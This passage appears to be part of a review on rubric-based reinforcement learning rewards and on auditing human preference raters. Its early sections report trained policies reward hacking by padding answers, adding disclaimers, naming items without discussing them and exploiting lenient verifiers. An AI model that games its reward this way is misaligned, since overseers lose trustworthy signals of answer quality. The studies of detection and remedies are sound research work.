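The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help with either verifier, although each part then earns credit separately under a weighted sum. The grading instructions in this study required a response to meet every part of a criterion, unless the criterion introduced examples with "such as", "for example" or "including", in which case one example was enough. If a criterion has "including" before a list of warnings, a response therefore needs to give only one of them.

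Three leading models are too expensive for many teams to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write ten responses to each question, and calculated how probable the same responses were without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

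The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as what the policy writes without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it. In each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training reward didn't help in deciding when to stop, because under the weak verifiers it kept rising until the end or almost the end.

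In the same analysis, the panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 when its prompt included the rubric. Training under the weak verifier never raised the policy's score above 0.38 when the prompt left the rubric out. The policy could write most of what the criteria required, but training hadn't taught it to work out those requirements from the question.

### When the rubric is incomplete

A good verifier can apply a bad rubric faithfully. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier against the original model on 500 prompts. Three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. Neither method produced a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the judges preferred the trained policy with the rubric but the original without it.

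The rubric-free judges also scored each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues link this growth to rubrics dominated by presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight, while absence criteria, which reward a response for avoiding something, such as a false claim, held 8.6%.

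During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, as one would expect, since a policy can add one to almost any medical answer.

The imbalance arises because a writer can list the facts a good answer about chest pain should contain, but not all the ways an answer might mislead. A catch-all criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers them in principle, but it works only if the verifier knows enough medicine to find the errors.

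The claim that presence criteria caused the decline is plausible but unproven, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Among a policy's responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while absence criteria had no such link with length. Responses that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was not larger, which fits a policy that says more at the same error rate. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and they didn't test the cause directly by retraining the policy with different proportions of presence and absence criteria.

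All the judges in this comparison were models, which may share blind spots with the verifiers. The rubric-free instructions also told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Because the instructions singled out this fault, 78.4% may overstate how often a neutral reader would prefer the original. On HealthBench prompts, the same judges scored the trained policy only 0.24 points lower overall than the original.

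Still, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal with other models. After a model was trained on medical rubrics with a weighted-sum reward, two judges compared it with the untrained model without seeing the rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%, so the size of the effect depends on the judge. In creative and other writing, both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't always lower quality.

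### Changing the scoring rule

Between August and October 2026, four studies proposed remedies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to gaps in the rubric, and tests this by keeping the same criteria and changing how their scores are combined.

The study reports two scores on medical questions. Coverage is the HealthBench score under detailed criteria written for each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is scored on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly and prominently. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded responses on both sets of criteria. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs per method.

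| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response length allowed | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Required groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Required groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

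Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness. Changing the weights or shortening the responses recovered almost none of it. The study's method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause. This clause names a fault that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric did slightly better than grouping alone, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

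In medicine, giving the whole list one score worked as well as using groups, and it is simpler. Groups did better in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the methods that kept the original criteria or rewrote them one by one recovered at most 3.2. So the scoring rule was only part of the problem in science.

None of the rewards restored the untrained model's appropriateness. Scores from different groups are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward, and ProRubric's responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate RubricHub's example responses raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric on HealthBench, which weakens the case for every method in the table. However, imitation lowered the model's scores by about five points on each of two tests of medical and scientific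 knowledge, while ProRubric maintained or improved them.

In a test that needed no training, the researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how many points each reward changed. Paraphrasing, which should not affect the reward, changed every reward by about one point.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
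| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the reward no more than a paraphrase might, and inserting a term into the response raised it eight times as much as the deletion lowered it. Anyone who sees these numbers before training can predict what the policy will learn. Grouping alone therefore didn't protect the key advice.

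### Random omission of criteria

With a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies "well organised" on one prompt earns the policy reward on every prompt with the same criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable.

On average, omission leaves the relative value of the criteria unchanged, but it makes the reward from each one vary. Suppose one response leads another by 6 points because of a single criterion, and a second pair has the same lead spread over three criteria worth 2 points each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of omission, both leads average 3 points. But the first is always 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.7. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal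 from tricks that depend on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then had both the verifier and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to new prompts. In the ordinary medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the verifier's score climbed to 72%. Omitting half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

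Omission slowed the decline but did not stop it. With omission, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in the ordinary run. The peaks hardly differed. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with omission, so a team with a reliable way to choose a stopping point would gain more by stopping early. Omission is most useful to teams that can't afford a stronger judge during training, and it costs them nothing extra.

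Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being omitted, all three are omitted together only 12.5% of the time. Omitting similar criteria as a block raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes. However, the study trained only one policy per condition.

A competing approach, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses to a prompt differ, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. It averaged 27.0% in medicine, perhaps because it concentrates the reward on whatever the policy is currently learning to exploit. Random omission doesn't address compensation either. A response that leaves out the ambulance can still make up the lost reward by meeting easy criteria, and it loses no reward at all when the ambulance criterion is the one omitted.

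### Revising the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon (2026) show in *MetaRubric* that verifiers often give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Both verifiers gave credit less often when the required content was missing, but still far too often.

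Because GRPO compares each response with its group's average, one false credit can also lower the other responses' advantages. Suppose four responses to the chest pain prompt deserve 4, 7, 7 and 6 points out of 15, and only the two with 7 mention an ambulance. The average is 6, so training reinforces those two. If the verifier wrongly credits the first response with mentioning an ambulance, its score rises to 9 and the average to 7.25, so training discourages the two responses that gave the right advice.

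In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the verifier scores each criterion three times, for whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and only the lowest score counts. A small separate model tries to answer factual questions from the response alone, which adds to the reward if the response contains the facts. After each stage of training, the system rewrites criteria that the policy's responses have shown to be ambiguous, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the revision preserves the original requirement and brings the verifier's scores closer to a reference panel's on other responses. It also shifts weight toward the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

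On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points on three models. Known answers make this better evidence than another rubric score. But the largest gain mostly reflects a weak baseline, because Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 70.8% on the same model, compared with 72.0% for MetaRubric. MetaRubric beat the best alternative algorithm for each model by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each configuration was run once.

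Qwen3-4B scored 9.04% on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard when retrained from the start with the final, revised rubric. The untrained model scored 8.83%, ordinary GRPO 10.56% and the full method 13.02%. Fan and Yoon interpret this as evidence that revisions help by matching the policy's current errors. If they are right, a team can't expect the same benefit from reusing a finished rubric. But the full method has several components and the results come from a single run, so it is hard to tell how much the revisions contributed.

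### Attacking the rubric before training

Loopholes in a rubric are best found before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search by attacking and repairing the rubric for up to seven rounds. In each round, one model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the response no longer gets full marks. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia passes. The repair adds a check for that error.

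The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

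Three small policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with those trained on other rubrics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9% before training. After training, it was 30.2% with the one-attempt rubrics, 32.4% with the best competing rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones.

It is less certain whether the repairs prevent reward hacking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence indirect. It is mainly that the gains remain after correcting for length and formatting. They don't report a stronger judge's scores during training, where the decline appeared in the studies by Mahmoud and by Yang and Guo. Any defect that the second model can't recognise will also remain after every round. And because the reward is still the fraction of criteria met, all with equal weight, a policy can make up for missing an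 essential criterion by meeting easier ones.

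## Checking the raters and the instrument

Even a well-built rubric works only if raters read the responses and report what they think. Some raters don't read them, some read them but answer to suit their own aims, and some have no opinion to report.

### Careless answers

The quickest shortcut for a rater comparing two responses is to always pick the first. If the interface shows responses in random order, these votes are random. But if it always puts the newer model's response first, 20 such raters in 100 turn an evenly matched pair into a 60–40 win for the newer model, a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.41. Always picking the longer response is worse, because randomizing the order doesn't help. The longer response gets these votes wherever it appears, so the reward model learns to favour length.

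A careless rater can give the same answer to every item on a yes/no list. If "yes" is always the favourable answer, answering "yes" throughout raises the score of every response that rater receives. A team can catch this by including two items that can't both be true, such as "Does it keep to three sentences?" and "Does it run past three sentences?"

A rater who answers "no" to every question is harder to notice when the faults on the list are rare. If 5% of responses contain a fault, a rater who never reports it is right 95% of the time. To catch this rater, a team has to plant responses with known faults.

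A rater can also paste the responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict. For an overall judgement, this passes on the chatbot's biases, including any bias towards flattery. For behavioural items, it replaces a person with a model verifier without the team's knowledge. Two raters who copy the same chatbot will usually agree, so copying can raise agreement while making the ratings less valid.

Nobody knows how often preference raters use language models to do their work, and the best-known estimates come from a writing task. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. In a follow-up with other colleagues, they estimated about 30%, and the figure fell by roughly half when they asked workers not to use a model and made copying text harder.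 Chatbots have become far more common since then, and a rater who copies a chatbot's verdict leaves no machine-written text to detect.

An AI may keep influencing people after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute had people classify images in a simulated medical diagnosis, some with advice from an AI that made systematic errors. In all three experiments, the people who had received advice kept making the same errors after it stopped. The task had clear criteria that participants could apply well unaided, so the effect on preference ratings could be larger or smaller. A later study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, reports that such a warning reduces the effect.

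### Answering to steer the model

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested whether people behave differently when they know an AI will learn from them. In five experiments, participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, so turning down a low offer costs money. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants playing for $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from WashU, the researchers' university.

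Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers than those who didn't, and they kept doing so after the training ended. But they may not have been trying to influence the AI. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool told WashU that the experiment might simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that the AI they were training would later respond to proposals from them or from other people. Someone who expects to make offers to the AI can earn more by teaching it to accept low ones, so a participant who wanted to maximise earnings would accept unfair offers during training. Participants rejected them, which the researchers interpret as a sign of intuition. But someone who had thought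 carefully and wanted a fair AI would also have rejected them, so the result is evidence that participants weren't trying to maximise earnings, but not that they failed to deliberate.

What people read about the training also matters. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but skipped the explanation of how this would work. They behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read it, those who did may have cared more about fairness from the start. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had much the same effect as a brief one.

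None of these participants rated text, and raters may care less about a chatbot's prose than about an unfair split. Still, a team should give all raters the same explanation of what their answers are for and check that they have read it. Otherwise, differences between raters may partly reflect who read the explanation.

Raters who want to steer a model have the most freedom with an overall judgement, because nobody can prove a stated preference false. Recording the strength of preferences can give them more influence, because under the scaled loss they can add weight to every vote by always answering "much better". They have less freedom with a question such as "Does it apologise?", because anyone can check the answer. A question such as "Is it biased?" leaves them almost as much freedom as an overall judgement.

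### Answers without a preference behind them

Attentive, sincere raters may still have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' responses on a spectrum from no real preference to a stable preference and divide them into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which the same person sometimes scored the same reply more than once.

| Type of response | One rater's scores for the same reply | Suggested treatment |
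|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference but answers anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting in reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeats the user's message | Fix the instrument or screen raters |
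| Genuine preference: the rater has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Use it for training |

Four consistency tests help tell these types apart. A team can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare a rater's answers to different items about the same value. For binary questions, the team measures the share of repeated items that get the same answer, and a rater who guesses will score about 50%. For scores out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a difference of about 15 points or more as inconsistent.

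By this standard, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of the similar exchanges they rated. The overall rate is unclear because the paper's main table reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%), while an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 out of 43,933 (54.9%).

The researchers then examined 44 cases in which a rater gave inconsistent scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, partly because they used that label when they could think of no plausible preference. A rater might also score the same greeting differently after seeing better or worse replies. Because the analysis started from inconsistent scores, it can't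 show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar requests. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase a reactor's power by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown.

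Some of these differences cancel out across raters. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so collecting more ratings would not remove the difference. The wording may have biased the raters, or they may have seen a real difference between the requests. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

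### What removing inconsistent raters changed

Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of inconsistency to decide which raters to remove:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

One way to check a rater's consistency is to divide how much their scores vary within a theme (a type of harm, such as loss of privacy) by how much they vary across unrelated requests. A ratio near 1 means the scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm score. Removing the raters with high ratios switched the majority label between harmful and harmless for 18.6% of prompts.

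A reliable rater can have a high ratio, because the requests within a theme differ. Suppose one rater scores five privacy requests at 95, 97, 98, 100 and 100, and another scores them at 20, 55, 70, 90 and 100. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater has the higher ratio, but may be distinguishing mild requests from serious ones. Scores near 100 also have little room to vary, which alone could explain a link between low ratios and high harm scores.

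The 18.6% figure is uncertain too. In simulations described in an appendix, five raters vote on each prompt. Labels changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters could vote, and for 11 when only the less consistent half could, compared with a vote drawn from all raters. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11.3%, and the two counts together would be 18.7%. The study doesn't report how many labels would have changed if it had removed half the raters at random. It also doesn't establish whether filtering improves a reward model.

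The team's own survey on wording had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm questions, one of which produced a statistically significant shift. Its figures are hard to reconcile because the average shift was 17.7 points, yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed any score by 15 points or more.

Screening raters in advance is unlikely to help much. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters to exclude.

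### Consistent raters with a different question in mind

A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes all four consistency tests, because the preference is real and stable. Suppose a user says they can't face clearing out their dead dog's bed. This rater prefers the reply that says where to dispose of it, and will choose it again a week later, with the replies in reverse order, or when the question is reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?"

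To find such a rater, a team can ask people to explain in their own words what they were judging. It can also include pairs in which one reply is more informative and the other more supportive, and see whether raters split into two stable groups. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning, a statistical check for items that work differently in different groups. This can show that a group reads a question differently, but the team may still need interviews to learn how.

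### Raters under strain

Working conditions could shift many raters' answers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who work under prolonged distress come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. Their paper sets out this hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but contains no measurements of raters or models.

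If distressed raters make a share f of the judgements, and distress changes their probability of choosing a given response by d, the overall probability changes by f × d. If f is 20% and d is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Adding more raters who work under the same conditions won't correct this shift.

Shared conditions also reduce the amount of independent information in a large dataset. With N raters in groups of n, and a correlation of ρ between the answers of people in the same group,

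effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation within groups (ρ) is 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation for preference raters. The evidence that rating work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

Only one of the paper's five predictions is directly about raters. It is that their preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The proposed pilot would instead give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3, a small open model, and check the reliability of measures such as how early a response offers validation. Even a positive result wouldn't show that distressed raters caused anything, especially since GPT-4o supplied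 preference ratings for this model's training. A company with its own raters could run a more direct test by showing them the same pair of responses early and late in a shift, and before and after distressing prompts.

### A sequence of tests

The following tests run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it detects | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat items in the same order, at least 20 items later | Guessing and unstable opinions | Any fixed habit, including always picking the first response |
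| Swap the order of the two responses | Choices based on position | Choices based on length, a fixed aim or a false belief |
| Reword the question without changing its meaning | Answers that depend on the wording | A private reading of "helpful" that fits both versions |
| Insert mismatched responses, as Hosking and colleagues did | Raters who don't read the prompt or response | Strategic raters, and careful raters who lack knowledge |
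| Compare a sample of ratings with experts' | Factual errors that most raters share | Errors that the experts share, and whose taste should count |
| Train a small reward model and inspect what it favours | Small biases that add up across the dataset | Features nobody thinks to test |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. With so few repeats per rater, a team can detect random guessing but not much else. If it requires at least 15 matching answers out of 20 on a two-way choice, only about 2% of raters who guess at random will pass, but about 20% of raters whose true consistency is 80% will fail. A borderline result therefore justifies collecting more repeats but not dismissing the rater.

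A rater who believes, for example, that the sun cools at dusk passes the first four tests. The mistake shows only when the rater's judgments are compared with those of someone who knows the physics or has time to look it up. Experts should therefore judge the sample before they see the ratings, then say which disagreements are about facts and which are about style.

The last test needs more than accuracy on held-out ratings. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, ratings from the same people contain the same bias, so a reward model that has learned it will still score well. A better check, used by Bharadwaj and colleagues, is to compare the reward model's preferences with raters' preferences on pairs of responses that differ in one feature, such as length. If only the reward model favours the longer response, it may be using length as a shortcut. If raters favour it too, the preference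 probably comes from the ratings.

### Disagreement about values

But raters may disagree because their values differ, and filtering would then erase legitimate views. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research showing that raters' beliefs and identities affect what they call toxic, and that models which preserve individual perspectives can outperform majority votes on subjective tasks.

Ghafouri and colleagues look for raters who contradict themselves. Someone who calls a request harmless every time passes their tests, even if everyone else calls it harmful. HelpSteer2-Preference instead kept only the three most similar votes for each pair, which can discard a dissenter who is consistent.

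Removing inconsistent raters can change which values the data represents. In PluriHarms, raters with high inconsistency ratios were more permissive on average. Removing them improves the labels if they were careless, but if they were responding to differences between requests that other raters ignored, it excludes their point of view from the data.

Raters may also be inconsistent because they have mixed feelings. Suppose 30 of 100 raters firmly believe a request is harmful, 20 firmly believe it is harmless, and 50 are torn and equally likely to answer either way. The expected vote is 55 to 45. Removing the torn raters changes it to 60 to 40, which doubles the log-odds from 0.20 to 0.41 although nobody has changed their mind. Giving these raters less weight instead would reduce the distortion but not eliminate it.

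The objection that filtering may exclude raters for their values is weak for factual questions, since the claim that the sun cools at dusk is false regardless of a rater's values. Before excluding inconsistent raters on questions of harm, tone or politics, a team should compare their answers with everyone else's on the repeated items they answered the same way both times. If those answers lean in one direction, the filter is removing a viewpoint as well as noise.

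## Using both kinds of question together

One instrument can ask both about errors that don't depend on a rater's values, such as a wrong drug dose, and about matters of preference, such as a warm tone. The order of the questions and the rule for combining the answers affect what the reward model learns.

### Items as a gate

In a gated design, raters first check each response against a few pass-or-fail items. They then compare the responses that pass on overall quality, and any response that fails is scored below all those that passed. Strengths in other areas can't make up for a failure, as they can in a weighted sum.

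A gate could help with votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, with length held equal. In the clearest cases, voters chose unsafe content over a correct refusal. A reward model trained on LMArena votes scored only 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern of voting against refusals most strongly, which raised the score to 46.2% without measurable harm to other abilities. This works like a gate added after the votes. However, they chose the pairs by the strength of the pattern, so they may also have reversed some fair votes against needless refusals.

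A gate makes every rating error more harmful. If five items each independently fail 3% of good responses by mistake, the gate rejects 14% of good responses. A gate also treats a small breach like a large one. During training, if all of the policy's responses to a prompt fail, they get the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Gates therefore suit a few serious faults that raters can identify reliably.

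### Items before the overall score

Raters can also answer items first, then use their answers to choose an overall score. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested this order on English–German translations. Raters marked each error as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these scores with those from a standard formula that subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

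The raters' own scores agreed more closely than the formula's with an independent expert evaluation's ranking of 12 translation systems and a human translator. One weakness of the formula is that it deducts twice as many points from a text that is twice as long but has the same error rate. The formula also depends on how readily raters mark errors. One group marked 0.45 errors per passage and another marked 1.00, yet the second group's average score was slightly higher (84.5 against 81.8).

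Overall scores from an earlier evaluation, in which raters hadn't marked errors, matched the expert ranking less well. But different people gave those scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking errors first.

Having annotators answer the items before giving an overall score corrects for inattention, but Hosking and colleagues found that the list of items can then shift the overall scores. The order of the items can also change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators marked tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 33.8% when the questions came in one specific order.

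The layout of the questions also affects models' answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that a model's answers on many criteria changed depending on whether it was asked about them together or separately. If raters see the whole list but the model verifier sees one item at a time, the team is in effect using two instruments.

### The overall judgement first, then reasons

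Asking for the overall judgement first keeps the item questions from influencing it. But the judgement can then influence the item answers, because a rater who has just chosen a response may be reluctant to report its faults. To avoid both effects, a team can give the two kinds of question to different people, as Hosking and colleagues did.

The reasons people give after making a choice carry some information. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written reasons with features that their method had found in the same pairs of responses. A language model judged that 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one of the four features present in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from those absent. The difference is large, but the 33.3% rate shows that a brief reason can easily match a feature by chance.

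Picking a reason from a list takes less time than writing one. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) derives 21 categories of reasons from people's choices and concludes that they cover more than 90% of human preferences. In a test with 50 raters, people picked "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. But people may settle for the nearest option, so infrequent use of "other" doesn't establish that the list contained their real reason.

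A model can instead guess the reasons for a choice. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), GPT-4o reads a recorded choice and picks a likely reason in each of five areas, including style and harmlessness. It must pick one in every area, even if that area played no part in the choice.

Reasons are especially risky as evidence of what a rater doesn't care about. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses reasons this way in a toy task about mushrooms. If someone prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, its weight may not matter to them. With text, a rater may not mention something because they missed it. Someone who picks the friendly sunset answer "because it's clear" may not have noticed the false claim, and a reward model trained on the same inference would learn that truth doesn't matter.

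### Predicting preferences from item answers

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, let overall choices determine how much each item counts. A language model scores both responses on 13 features, including factuality, readability, repetition and detail. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict which response people preferred:

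P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ weight × (A's feature score − B's feature score))

Suppose this method gives friendly openings a weight of +2.0 and false claims a weight of −0.9. The friendly sunset answer has both features and the dry one has neither, so the friendly answer scores 1.1 higher and the model predicts that 75% of raters will prefer it. A designer who sees these weights can set the one for friendly openings to zero. The friendly answer then scores 0.9 lower than the dry one, the predicted share falls to 29%, and training favours the true explanation. But if nobody had listed friendly openings as a feature, part of their effect would be included in the weights of features that accompany them, such as length, and the designer might not recognise it there.

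Go and colleagues used their models to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model. Claude 2 then compared each pick with a random response from the same set.

| Reward model | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Features scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |

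The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods used the same base model and data. Features helped considerably on the Anthropic data, but the difference on the other dataset is well within the margin of error, and no people judged the results on either.

The compositional models were also more stable. Go and colleagues fitted two models to separate halves of the data and used one to select responses. The two models' scores stayed closer together than those of two ordinary reward models, which is plausible because a compositional model fits only 14 weights to the preferences, including one for length. But this comparison, like Bai and colleagues' split-data experiment, can't reveal errors common to both halves, such as GPT-3.5 mistaking a confident falsehood for a fact.

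Not all 13 features are simpler than an overall judgement, either. One is "helpfulness", which had the largest weight in the GPT-3.5 version on the Anthropic data.

Sometimes no set of weights fits a person's choices. Suppose a rater picks a response that is two points ahead on accuracy and one behind on tone, then rejects another with the same score differences. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) looked for such conflicts among 80 raters, using between one and eight early comparisons from each. A conflict may be a careless mistake, or it may reflect a rule such as "accuracy comes first when medicine is involved", which a gate can express but a fixed weight can't. The study concludes that weights need a separate check even when they fit the rater's choices.

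### Finding new items in overall choices

Movva and colleagues looked for items without deciding in advance what might matter. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one response's list from the other's. They used a small neural network to represent each difference with about four of 32 learned features. GPT-5 then described each feature from five pairs that showed it strongly, and they used a regression to estimate the feature's effect on the votes.

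Across seven datasets, these features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model scored 0.766. The features also showed that the datasets conflict. In Anthropic's data, for example, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points, whereas LMArena voters penalized refusals.

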